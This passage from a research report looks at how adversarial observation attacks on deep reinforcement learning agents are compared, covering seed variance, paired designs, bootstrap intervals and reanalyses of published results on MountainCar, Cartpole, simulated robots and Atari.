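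The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because Russo and Proutiere did not publish the five per-seed averages for each column, from which it could have been estimated. The advantage of guided exploration disappears at a correlation of about 0.04, while the learned attack's advantage over the gradient-based one remains up to about 0.32. If the seeds were used only to draw starting states, the true correlation may well be close to zero.

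### Evaluation seeds, victim seeds and attacker seeds

Even a perfect standard error for the MountainCar table would have a narrow meaning, because "seed" can refer to three sources of randomness. An evaluation seed determines the starting states and any other randomness during the test. A victim seed determines the victim's initial network weights and the experience it trains on, and an attacker seed does the same for a learned attacker. A gradient-based attack is not trained, though it may use random numbers for restarts or noise.

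More evaluation seeds give a more precise estimate of the damage one trained attacker does to one trained victim, but they don't show how that damage would change if someone retrained the attacker. A claim such as "learned attacks do more damage than gradient-based ones to DQN agents" also covers attackers and victims that nobody has trained yet, so more evaluation seeds alone can't support it.

Suppose an experimenter trains n_V victims and n_A attackers against each, then runs n_E episodes for each attacker. If each source of variation is independent of the others, the variance of the estimated loss is

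σ_V²/n_V + σ_A²/(n_V n_A) + σ_E²/(n_V n_A n_E),

where σ_V, σ_A and σ_E are the standard deviations between victims, between attackers of the same victim, and between episodes.

An invented example has σ_V at 10 points, σ_A at 8 and the standard deviation across episodes at 35, which is close to the spread in the MountainCar table. With one victim, one attacker and 500 episodes, the true standard error is 12.9, and running 5,000 episodes only reduces it to 12.8. Spreading the original 500 episodes over five victims with two attackers each reduces it to 5.4. The single-victim design also offers no way to estimate σ_V or σ_A, so an experimenter using it would calculate a standard error of 1.6 from the episodes and not know that it was too low.

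Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the variance due to training seeds and to evaluation noise for two kinds of agent in a small grid task, one with memory and one without. He trained each kind on 30 seeds and replayed every trained network three more times on the same 64 maps. Differences between training seeds, including differences in how each network performed on particular maps, made up 75% of the variance in the gap between the two agents' success rates, and evaluation noise made up the rest. Detecting a 10-point gap took 11 training seeds with one evaluation of each agent and 9 with three.

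He got a very different answer for a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, where evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance and detecting a 10-point difference took 93 seeds. When he replayed the saved networks, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. An experimenter who only records whether an attack pushed the return below some threshold risks the same problem.

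The components will differ for attacks, and an experimenter can estimate them with a short pilot. Let D be the standard deviation, across victims, of the gap between two attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, the experimenter needs about 7.85 × D²/δ² victims. If D is 15 points, this is 18 victims for a gap of 10 points and 5 for a gap of 20. The formula uses a normal approximation, so it slightly underestimates the number of victims needed when that number is small.

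General rules for how many seeds to use differ. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must obey safety limits, trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and narrowed little after that. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

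Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of their DQN agents failed badly on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. A sample of ten runs misses every such failure about 60% of the time, which makes the reported average too high and the interval too narrow. About 30 runs gave an accurate average in that task. *Position* (2024), which examines the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, puts the minimum for trustworthy bootstrap intervals at 100 seeds for each algorithm and task. The right number depends mostly on how often rare, extreme runs occur. Attacks may well produce such runs, since only some attackers may discover a trap like state C in the earlier example.

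### Pairing the runs

Both attackers can face the same victim from the same starting state with the same random events. The experimenter then averages the differences between matched episodes, and luck that affects both attackers cancels out. For n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n,

where ρ is now the correlation between matched results. Independent runs lack the last term. When the two attacks have equal spread, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of episodes.

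Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in an economic simulation, comparing learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two conditions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for output and wealth inequality. Under one objective, the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039. Pairing the runs, instead of treating them as independent, narrowed the interval for this estimate from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027].

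Pairing will probably help less than this when comparing two attackers, because they steer the victim into different situations and the shared starting state matters less as the episode goes on. Pairing can increase the variance if the starting states that favor one attacker hinder the other. The experimenter can check this by calculating ρ from the results.

The two runs can have different random events even when they share a seed. If the attacker and the environment draw from one random number generator, an attacker that uses extra numbers for restarts shifts every later draw, and the two environments soon differ. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate generators for the agent and the environment, and an attack experiment needs a third for the attacker. A fixed seed may still not reproduce a run exactly because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, computations on graphics cards can vary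 slightly between runs.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a paired design. Every variant of its learning method uses the same 50 training seeds, and each comparison averages the 50 differences between runs with the same index. The variants with neural networks initialize their weights from a separate random stream.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

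The experimenter fixes the victims, the norm, the list of budgets and the discounting convention before training anything. For a small task like MountainCar, a reasonable design has ten victims trained from different seeds, three learned attackers for each victim, and a set of 100 starting states. At 40,000 steps per attacker, training the 30 attackers takes 1.2 million steps for each budget, which is less than a single SA-RL run on a simulated robot. If a larger task forces a smaller design, it is better to cut episodes than victims.

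If the experimenter tunes the attackers, the episodes used to choose the best one should be separate from those used to report its strength. Suppose 100 attackers are equally strong and each is tested on 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 35 points. Chance alone will make the best of them look about 12 points stronger than it is. Patterson and colleagues describe the same bias in choosing settings for agents, and the usual remedy, which is to measure the winner again on new seeds. The gradient-based attack should get a comparable search over its step sizes and restarts, because otherwise the comparison partly reflects how much tuning each method received.

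Each victim then faces every attack, and no attack, from all 100 starting states. For each victim, the experimenter averages the gap between the two attacks over attackers and starting states, which leaves ten numbers. A cluster bootstrap turns them into an interval:

1. Draw ten victims at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the attackers and episodes that belong to each drawn victim.
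3. Recalculate the average gap. For percentage losses, recalculate the unattacked return as well, since it is also an estimate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Resampling single episodes instead would treat them as independent and bring back the error in the naive standard error of 2.2.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few victims. Three victims allow only ten different resamples, and the bootstrap interval extends roughly 1.6 standard errors each way, compared with 4.3 for a t interval. With five victims, the figures are about 1.75 and 2.8. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow. A t interval on the victims' averages is safer in such cases, though it assumes that those averages are roughly normally distributed. Even when a difference passes the test, the estimate of its size may be imprecise.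 In an example with two groups of five seeds, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports a bootstrap interval for the difference from 259 to 1,564, so the sign is fairly clear but the upper end is six times the lower.

Results should include the distribution of losses as well as the average. In the MountainCar table, each attack has some episodes at the 200-frame limit and others about as short as the best unattacked ones, so few episodes are close to the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each value. The equivalent curve for attacks plots the share of episodes with a loss above each value. It would distinguish an attack that lengthens every episode a little from one that stops the car from reaching the goal in half of them.

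They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. This works well for combining many games with very different scores, but it is a poor summary of an attack's damage because the bottom quarter may contain the episodes in which the attack worked. Patterson and colleagues raise the same objection when the discarded runs are an agent's catastrophic failures. To judge whether a particular victim is safe, they would report a tolerance interval. It estimates the range that covers, say, 90% of individual runs, and it does not shrink towards the average as runs accumulate.

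Even large experiments can miss rare outcomes. If none of 50 attackers finds a way to trap the victim, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, still extends to a success rate of 7.1%.

Finally, the experimenter should train an attacker for each budget ε and plot the loss against ε, with an interval around the difference between the attacks. Neither attack changes the victim's actions when ε is very small, and both may cause the largest loss an episode allows when ε is very large, so the gap is widest in between. An experimenter who reports only one budget could therefore pick one that makes either attack's advantage look larger or smaller than it usually is.

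A full set of curves also creates many chances for a false finding. Four tasks and seven budgets give 28 comparisons, and if the attacks were equally strong, one or two of the 95% intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Here that means 99.8% intervals, which are considerably wider and need more victims to be useful. An experimenter with too few victims can name one task and one budget in advance as the main test and treat the rest of the curves as exploratory.

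## The comparison on MountainCar, Cartpole, LunarLander and Pong

Russo and Proutiere published the first direct comparison of the two kinds of attack in July 2019. Their learned attack lowered the victim's return more than the gradient-based attack did in all four control tasks, often by a wide margin. But the comparison used a weakened version of the original gradient-based attack and few victims, so it is hard to tell how much of the margin came from planning ahead.

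### The design

The tasks are standard test problems. In one version of MountainCar, the car's engine has three settings, and in the other it can apply any force within a range. In LunarLander, the victim fires a main engine and side thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad.

| Task | State | Victim's actions | Victim algorithm | Victim's training steps | Attacker's training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
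| MountainCar | 2 numbers | 3 choices | DQN, DRQN | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Cartpole | 4 numbers | 2 choices | DQN, DRQN | 22,000 | 40,000 |
| Continuous MountainCar | 2 numbers | 1 continuous | DDPG | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| LunarLander | 8 numbers | 2 continuous | DDPG | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Pong | 84 × 84 image | Joystick moves | DQN | 4 million | 2 million |

The researchers trained three DQN victims and one DRQN victim for each of the first two tasks, and three DDPG victims for each of the two continuous tasks. They trained each victim until its average score over 100 episodes was within 5% of a reference score from OpenAI Gym, the library that supplies the tasks. They then trained one DDPG attacker for each control task, against one of that task's victims, with ε = 0.05.

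Each attack ran against every victim for 30 episodes on each of 10 seeds, but the gradient-based attack ran for only 10 episodes per seed in the continuous tasks. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout. The gradient-based attack was the worst-action attack, which had proved more damaging than the best-action attack. The comparison did not include random noise of the same size, so it does not show how much damage an untargeted disturbance does in the control tasks.

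### Results at ε = 0.05

The table shows the average change in discounted return. The first pair of columns covers only the victim the attacker trained on, and the second pair averages over all victims of that type.

| Task and victim | Gradient-based, training victim | Learned, training victim | Gradient-based, all victims | Learned, all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, DQN | −14.5% | −49.9% | −14.5% | −28.5% |
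| MountainCar, DRQN | −8.2% | −16.8% | −8.2% | −16.8% |
| Cartpole, DQN | −6.3% | −16.5% | −5.3% | −16.8% |
| Cartpole, DRQN | −4.7% | −13.8% | −3.8% | −14.5% |
| Continuous MountainCar, DDPG | −1.0% | −10.4% | −1.5% | −11.0% |
| LunarLander, DDPG | +0.4% | −17.9% | +1.3% | −11.8% |

The learned attack causes a larger loss of discounted return than the gradient-based attack in every row. Against DQN and DRQN victims, the loss is roughly two to four times as large. In the continuous tasks, the ratio is much larger or meaningless because the gradient-based attack has almost no effect.

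Discounting makes some of these losses look smaller than they are. A Cartpole victim earns 1 for every frame the pole stays up, and its reference score of 195 is consistent with the version of the task that ends after 200 frames. If every episode under attack had the same length, a loss of 16.5% would mean the pole fell after 128 frames with γ applied per frame, or 159 with γ applied per decision. The gradient-based attack's 6.3% loss would mean it fell after 166 or 184 frames, respectively.

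LunarLander may have the opposite problem, because a late landing reward can leave the discounted baseline close to zero, as in the earlier spacecraft example. Russo and Proutiere did not publish that baseline.

### Does the learned attack transfer to other victims?

Russo and Proutiere saw no real difference between the results for the training victim and the averages over all victims, and concluded that their attacks generalise well. This holds on Cartpole and continuous MountainCar, but on MountainCar the loss of discounted return caused by the learned attack falls from 49.9% for the training victim to 28.5% on average over all victims.

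If 28.5% is the average of three victims and one of them lost 49.9%, the other two lost (3 × 28.5 − 49.9)/2 = 17.8% on average. Those two lost 14.5% under the gradient-based attack, so the learned attack's lead shrinks from 35 percentage points on its training victim to about 3 on the victims it was not trained on. The same calculation for LunarLander gives a loss of 8.8% on the other two victims, about half the loss on the training victim.

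The labels on the MountainCar figures leave some doubt about this. The figure with −28.5% is not captioned as an average over victims. The gradient-based attack has a mean of −14.5% in both MountainCar figures, which would be a coincidence if one covers three victims and the other only one. But in the main text, the average loss over all victims is 30% at ε = 0.07, which is consistent with a loss of 28.5% at ε = 0.05 and hard to reconcile with 49.9%.

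If both figures instead show the same victim, they must come from different runs, perhaps with different attackers. The learned attack's damage would then vary by more than 20 points between runs, which would be just as much of a problem for a comparison that relies on one attacker per task.

The Cartpole figures are similarly puzzling because they give two different pairs of averages for DRQN, although the paper lists only one DRQN victim for that task. If the pairs come from separate tests of that victim, the averages changed by about one percentage point between tests. A change of that size hardly matters for the learned attack's lead on Cartpole, which is about ten points, but it does matter for smaller differences.

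### A weak gradient-based baseline

Russo and Proutiere left out the original attack's search over step lengths and used each perturbation without checking that it worked. Pattanaik and colleagues had presented this check as an advantage over the best-action attack, which lacks it.

Cartpole shows why this makes the results hard to interpret. With two actions, a worst-action attacker only has to find an observation that makes the victim push the cart the other way. The learned attacker could do better by finding such observations in states where a full-length gradient step misses them, or by leaving the victim alone until a wrong push does lasting harm. Only the second requires planning. An exhaustive search over the allowed observations would distinguish between these explanations, and because each observation has only four coordinates, a large random sample comes close to an exhaustive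 search.

The training budgets may also have favoured the learned attack. It trained for 40,000 to 60,000 steps against a particular victim, while the gradient-based attack had no training and used a single gradient per observation. Because the networks were so small, a few hundred extra passes through the victim's network at each step would have needed little compute.

### How an attack can leave the return unchanged or higher

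On LunarLander, the victims scored slightly better under the gradient-based attack than without it. This could have several causes, and the published data are not enough to tell them apart.

The attack may barely change the victim's action, because the DDPG victims' last layer is a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If the number entering this layer is 3, the engine runs at 99.5% of full power, and an attack that lowers the number to 2.5 still leaves the engine at 98.7%. A car that climbs the hill by pushing nearly as hard as it can in one direction and then the other would be hard to disturb this way.

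The critic may also be wrong about which actions are worse for the victim. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024), which tests attacks on agents trained from fixed datasets, warns that an attack that uses the critic may fail when the Q-values are inaccurate, and proposes training a better critic for the attack. Suppose the best engine setting in some state is 0.6, the victim chooses 0.5, and the critic wrongly puts the best setting at 0.4. To lower the critic's value, the attacker raises the setting towards 0.6, which helps the victim. This could happen in LunarLander, where the critics had only 30,000 steps of training and a victim within 5% of the reference score can still improve.

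The worst-action attack cannot raise the expected return if the Q-values are exact and the search is complete, by the earlier argument from policy iteration. A real increase would therefore mean that the critic or the search had failed. The possible error in the published gradient formula for continuous actions would be one such failure.

Even an attack that makes the victim choose a worse action can achieve little if the victim recovers. An attacker looking one step ahead has no reason to keep pushing in the same direction. In LunarLander, it may tilt the spacecraft left at one step and right at the next, so that the two disturbances partly cancel. A learned attacker can discover that a steady push in one direction eventually tips the craft over. This would be a benefit of planning, but Russo and Proutiere did not publish the perturbations or flight paths that could confirm it.

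Finally, the increase may be due to chance. The gradient-based attack's figure for the training victim is an average over 100 episodes. If the return of a single episode varies with a standard deviation of 20% of the baseline, the standard error of that average is 2 points, so +0.4% can't be distinguished from no effect. The average over all three victims, +1.3%, would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The paper shows smoothed distributions of the losses instead of standard errors, and the smoothing is widest for LunarLander, so the real spread is hard to recover.

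### Memory

The DRQN victims lost less return than the DQN victims under both attacks, and Russo and Proutiere concluded that memory makes a victim harder to attack. They reason that false observations hide the true state, which turns the task into a partially observable MDP, where the latest observation is not enough to choose the best action but earlier ones may help. For example, if the car was on the left slope and moving left a moment ago, a reading that puts it further right is suspicious.

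The DRQN victims were trained without attacks, so they had no training in detecting such contradictions. Russo and Proutiere instead rely on a 2015 finding by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone that recurrent agents trained with complete information still perform fairly well when some of it is missing.

The largest difference is on MountainCar, where the learned attack reduced discounted return by 49.9% for the DQN victim and 16.8% for the DRQN victim. It is unclear which victim the attacker trained on for the DRQN result. The text describes one attacker per task, trained against one victim, but according to the caption for that result, the attacker faced the victim it had trained on.

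If the attacker trained only on a DQN victim, the fair comparison for the DRQN victim is with the other two DQN victims. They lost an estimated 17.8%, about the same as the DRQN victim, so the apparent benefit of memory could be due only to the attack transferring poorly to other victims. If a separate attacker trained on the DRQN victim, it still saw only the current state and could not track what the victim remembered, so the smaller loss might reflect the attacker's limited information.

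The gradient-based attack is cleaner evidence because it computes its gradients from the victim it is attacking. On MountainCar, the loss was 8.2% for the DRQN victim and 14.5% for the DQN victims. On Cartpole, the losses for the training victims were 4.7% for DRQN and 6.3% for DQN. These differences suggest that memory helps, but there was only one DRQN victim per task, and individual DQN victims may differ from each other by as much. The paper's table of network sizes also omits the DRQN victims, so a difference in size could have contributed.

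### Continuous actions

Russo and Proutiere also concluded that the DDPG victims were harder to attack, which they attribute to smoother policies. The two versions of MountainCar look like a good test of this, since they have the same car and hill. At ε = 0.07, the learned attack reduced discounted return by an average of 30% for the DQN victims and 13% for the DDPG victims.

The rewards are different, though. In the first version, the victim loses 1 for every frame it takes to reach the top. In the continuous version it earns 100 on arrival, minus a small charge for energy along the way. If the attack only delays the car, a rough conversion turns both percentages into frames of delay:

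| | Loss of 30%, DQN victims | Loss of 13%, DDPG victims |
|---|---|---|
| γ applied per frame | 79 frames | 10 to 14 frames |
| γ applied per decision | 37 frames | 35 to 55 frames |

The ranges for the DDPG victims depend on how much energy the car uses. If γ applies per frame, the DDPG victims were much harder to delay. If it applies once per decision (every four frames), the attack delayed them at least about as long as the DQN victims, and the difference between 30% and 13% comes from the reward formula. Since we don't know how γ was applied, these results can't show that continuous actions made the victims more resistant.

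The LunarLander results are also harder to interpret because Russo and Proutiere left some state coordinates unnormalised, which they suggest is why a major loss would take a budget of at least 0.1. If one coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and another from −2 to 2, a shift of 0.05 covers 5% of the first range but only 1.25% of the second. This would weaken both attacks, so it does not explain why only one worked. But it makes LunarLander's losses at ε = 0.05 weak evidence of whether its victims were more robust than those in other tasks.

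### Pong

In Pong, the attacker moves one object by one pixel at each step. The victim began with the maximum score, and after the attacker had trained for 500 episodes, the victim's score was close to −20. Russo and Proutiere give −20 as the lowest possible score, but the true minimum is −21, because a game ends when one side has 21 points. They say that the attacker can bring the score this low in fewer episodes with better training settings. Their sample images show that moving one object by one pixel can greatly change the victim's preferences among its actions.

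The learning curve also provides a rough control. At the start of training, the attacker chose 95% of its shifts at random, and the victim still won by the maximum margin. Random one-pixel shifts therefore seem to do little harm, and the damage comes from choosing which object to move and when.

There is no gradient-based result to compare this with, because the attack of Huang and colleagues works under the different constraints described earlier. It also adjusts every pixel with 32-bit precision, while the attack of Russo and Proutiere alters only a few pixels and is limited to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image.

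A fair one-step attack for comparison would nevertheless have been easy to build without gradients. At each step the attacker has only eight shifts to choose from, or nine options if it may also leave the image unchanged. It could pass all nine images through the victim's network and show the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value for the true image. This attack would have the same options as the learned one and would need no training. If it also brought the score down to −20, planning would be unnecessary in Pong. If the victim still won most points, that would be better evidence for planning than any result on the four control tasks, because both attackers would search all their options.

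### What a repeat should change

The most useful change would be a stronger one-step attack. In both versions of MountainCar, the attacker could check a thousand evenly spaced observations within the budget at every step and use the one that leads to the lowest Q-value. For larger states, the attack should take several gradient steps with restarts. For continuous actions, the critic should always receive the true state. The comparison should also include random noise of the same size as a control.

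A repeat should also vary the critic separately from the search. The learned attack differs from the gradient-based one in that its critic learns from attacked episodes and a trained network produces its perturbations. An experimenter could take a critic trained under attack and minimise its value with the worst-action attack's step-by-step search. If this hybrid did as much damage as the learned attack, the critic would account for the advantage, but if it did no more than the ordinary worst-action attack, the trained network would be the likelier cause.

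The protocol set out earlier would already give each victim several attackers of its own and retrain them from scratch for each budget. The DRQN victims also need attackers with memory, and there should be as many DRQN victims as DQN victims, with networks of similar size. The comparison should also fully normalise the LunarLander state and report the unattacked return for every task.

The experiments need only inexpensive hardware. Russo and Proutiere ran them on a desktop computer with a single GTX 1080, a graphics card from 2016.

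## The comparison on simulated robots and Atari games

Russo and Proutiere's control tasks have states of two to eight numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on simulated robots, whose states have 11 to 111 numbers. Sun and colleagues added Atari games, where an observation has thousands of pixels. A learned attack usually did the most damage, but which learned attack did so varied. SA-RL, which trains a network to output the perturbation itself, was very effective on robots but almost useless on Atari, where a simple gradient-based attack easily beat it.

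Both papers report the plain sum of an episode's rewards, so their losses are undiscounted. Discounting would probably not change the ranking on a robot that keeps moving at a steady speed. It could change the ranking in Pong, where a game takes many hundreds of decisions. With γ = 0.99 per decision, the first 300 decisions would carry about 95% of the weight.

### Four simulated robots

The victims are PPO agents, one for each robot, trained without attacks and rewarded mainly for moving forward. The table shows their average reward over 50 episodes. ε limits the perturbation of each coordinate separately. Robust Sarsa follows the gradient of a critic trained specifically for the attack. PA-AD learns which action to make the victim take, then uses the victim's gradient to find a perturbation that produces it.

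| Robot | State coordinates | ε | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

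Both learned attacks beat both gradient-based attacks on every robot. But Robust Sarsa causes 83% to 94% as much loss as SA-RL, which is much closer than Russo and Proutiere's gradient-based attack came to their learned one. On all four robots, switching from the action-difference attack to Robust Sarsa adds more loss than switching from Robust Sarsa to SA-RL. On Walker2d, the first switch adds 1,533 points and the second adds 250.

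Much of Robust Sarsa's strength comes from its critic. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack based on the victim's own critic, which left rewards of 1,464 on Hopper, 3,424 on Walker2d, 5,761 on HalfCheetah and 4,934 on Ant. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it did less damage than random noise. An experimenter who used only that attack as the gradient-based baseline would greatly overestimate the benefit of planning.

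Some of the gaps between attacks are uncertain. The 250-point gap between Robust Sarsa and SA-RL on Walker2d has a standard error of about 118 if the 50 episodes are independent. Each figure is also the lowest found in a search, and SA-RL had more chances to get a lucky result because its search covered 100 to 200 attackers, while Robust Sarsa's covered only 30 critics. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL leads PA-AD by 304 points with a standard error of about 53, so chance variation between episodes probably doesn't explain the lead. But each robot had only one victim, so neither result shows how the attacks would rank against other PPO agents.

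### Stopping a robot and turning it around

Zhang and colleagues found that Robust Sarsa makes the HalfCheetah and Ant robots stop moving, which still earns them a positive reward, though less than a tenth of the usual amount, whereas SA-RL makes them run backwards, which earns a negative reward for as long as it continues.

Robust Sarsa's critic learns only from unattacked episodes. Those episodes contain few states, if any, in which the robot is standing still or moving backwards, so the critic's estimates for such states are mostly extrapolated. SA-RL trains in the situations its own perturbations create, and it receives a reward for every step the robot takes in the wrong direction. This is a likely explanation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it, which they could have done by retraining Robust Sarsa's critic on attacked episodes.

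Whether the attacker gains by making the robot run backwards also depends on the rules of the task. Hopper and Walker2d earn a bonus for every step they stay upright, and their episodes end when they fall, so a quick fall is close to the worst outcome for the victim. HalfCheetah's episodes always run to full length. Stopping HalfCheetah causes a loss of nearly 100%, and making it run backwards can cause a loss of more than 100%.

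### Victims with memory

Zhang and colleagues also used an SA-RL attacker with memory to attack PPO victims that had memory. The two types of victim earn different rewards when unattacked, so the table shows percentage losses, first for victims without memory and then for victims with it.

| Robot | Action-difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 55%, 22% | 75%, 73% | 80%, 74% |
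| Walker2d | 36%, 11% | 70%, 55% | 76%, 45% |
| HalfCheetah | 74%, 15% | 93%, 48% | 109%, 116% |
| Ant | 69%, 33% | 95%, 81% | 115%, 109% |

The action-difference attack is much weaker against victims with memory on all four robots. On three of them, SA-RL causes nearly the same percentage loss whether or not the victim has memory. So memory seems to protect against an attack that disturbs each action separately, but much less against one that can work toward the same goal over many steps.

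This casts doubt on Russo and Proutiere's conclusion that memory makes a victim harder to attack, because their learned attacker had no memory of its own. Walker2d is the exception, where the victim earned 1,259 under Robust Sarsa and 1,523 under SA-RL, but the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. The Walker2d victim with memory also performed much worse without an attack, earning 2,785 compared with 4,472 for the one without memory.

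### Atari games

Sun and colleagues attacked seven DQN victims and six victims trained with A2C, an actor-critic method whose agents draw their actions at random from the probabilities they have learned. They averaged each score over 1,000 episodes. Besides the attacks already described, they included a version of the best-action attack that Korkmaz published in 2020. It takes ten gradient steps and carries some momentum from each step to the next. The results for the DQN victims were:

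| Game | ε | No attack | Best-action | Best-action with momentum | Worst-action | Action-difference | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
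| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

SA-RL barely changed most of these scores. The largest loss it caused, on Seaquest, was almost the same as the loss from random noise, which left the victim with a score of 8,177. It also did no more damage than random noise to the A2C victims. The single-step best-action attack, which needs no training, did more damage than SA-RL to all 13 victims.

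PA-AD left the lowest average score in all 13 cases, and in Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham it reduced the DQN victim's score to the minimum. But the best gradient-based attack often did nearly as much damage, causing between 57% and nearly 100% of PA-AD's loss, with a median of 88%. On DQN Seaquest, PA-AD's lead over the momentum attack was 33 points with a standard error of about 38, so the two are effectively tied. On A2C Pong, the momentum attack reduced the score to −11 and PA-AD reduced it to −13.

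No single gradient-based attack was strongest against every victim. The momentum attack was best or joint best against 11 victims, the worst-action attack was best on DQN RoadRunner, and the action-difference attack was best on A2C Seaquest, where it cut the score from 1,752 to 46. An attacker limited to gradient-based attacks should therefore try all three objectives.

The worst-action attack did less damage than the best-action attack in six of the seven DQN games, even though it accounts for how harmful each action is. This may be because the budgets were tiny. A best-action attacker succeeds if the victim switches to any other action, whereas a worst-action attacker aims for one particular action, which may not be possible within the budget. In RoadRunner, the victim's average score under the worst-action attack was 5,765, with a standard deviation of 12,331. Scores in that game cannot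 fall below zero, so the victim probably scored close to zero in most episodes and very well in a few.

Twelve of the 13 budgets are smaller than one step in shade on an 8-bit screen, so at those budgets the attacker must change the numbers inside the victim's software.

### Why SA-RL fails on pixels

An Atari victim takes four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input, or 28,224 numbers. SA-RL begins by trying nearly random changes to these numbers, and their effects on the victim's output mostly cancel out. If the output is equally sensitive to each of n inputs, a gradient sign step moves it by an amount proportional to n. Random signs typically move it by an amount proportional to √n, so the gradient step has about √n times the effect.

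That factor is about 3 for Hopper, 4 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 11 for Ant and 168 for an Atari game. Random noise had less effect on tasks with a larger factor. It reduced reward by 34% on Hopper, 33% on Walker2d, 23% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant. On Atari, it reduced the score by less than 4% for 12 of the 13 victims. The budgets also differ between these tasks, so observation size is probably only part of the reason.

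SA-RL can learn little from its early trials when random noise has almost no effect. Every perturbation changes a robot's motor commands a little, so SA-RL can still learn from small differences in reward, but an Atari agent's chosen action may not change at all.

PA-AD avoids this problem by using a gradient search to find the pixel changes. Sun and colleagues tested how often such a search could make two networks of similar design produce a randomly chosen output. With ε = 0.005 and 100 steps, it succeeded on 15% of attempts against an image classifier and 100% against a DQN agent playing Pong. They attribute the difference to training, because a classifier learns to push the correct label's score far above the others, while DQN only learns to estimate each action's value, and those values may be very close together.

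When the gradient can produce almost any action, the attacker mainly has to choose which one to produce. This may be why planning helps PA-AD so much on some games. PA-AD still uses a gradient at every step, so its success does not show that an attacker can do without gradients on images. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) gives the same account of the two methods, saying that PA-AD makes large observations such as Atari screens manageable by dividing the task.

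SA-RL can be weaker than PA-AD even when observations are small. On MountainCar, where the state has just two numbers, Sun and colleagues trained both attacks for the same number of steps against a DQN victim. SA-RL reduced the victim's reward to −128, and PA-AD reduced it to −199.45, almost the minimum of −200. Every frame before the car reaches the top has the same reward, so a good perturbation has no effect on reward until much later, when the car arrives late or not at all. PA-AD changes the victim's behaviour more from the start, so even its early trials are likely to delay the car. On Cartpole, which has four numbers in its state and two actions, the attacks ended up equally strong, though PA-AD needed fewer training steps.

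### How equal the contest was

The robot results are fairer to SA-RL than one might expect from a paper that introduces a rival method. Sun and colleagues report exactly the same figures as Zhang and colleagues for random noise, the action-difference attack, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, so they presumably reused them. SA-RL's results therefore come from its own designers, who kept the best of 100 to 200 attackers, while Sun and colleagues kept the best of 50 for PA-AD. A larger search is therefore unlikely to explain PA-AD's lead on Ant.

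The Atari results deserve more caution, because Sun and colleagues ran all the attacks themselves. They trained SA-RL and PA-AD with the same algorithm for the same number of frames, 5 million against DQN victims and 10 million against A2C victims. They list the same learning rate for both attackers against each type of victim, and describe no search for settings that suit SA-RL.

This matters because only one of SA-RL's 216 combinations of settings worked well on Walker2d. If the success rate were the same on Atari and SA-RL had one attempt per victim, it would have about a 94% chance of failing against all 13 victims. The results therefore show that SA-RL fails on Atari without extensive tuning. Tuning alone would probably not be enough, because random pixel changes cancel out, but nobody has shown this directly.

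Even with equal training, the attacks also differ in access, since only PA-AD uses the victim's network. Sun and colleagues accept that SA-RL suits an attacker without that access, provided the state is fairly small.

The gradient-based attacks used the least computation. The plain best-action attack took one step per observation and the other gradient-based attacks took ten, while PA-AD trained for millions of frames before it was tested. In the median game, the best gradient-based attack caused 12% less loss than PA-AD. Part of that gap might come from poor searches, and running the gradient-based attacks with more steps and several restarts would show how much.

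Sun and colleagues also chose a separate ε for each game, and a different choice could widen or narrow the gaps between attacks. They partly address this by plotting scores over a range of ε values for three games per type of victim, and PA-AD did the most damage throughout.

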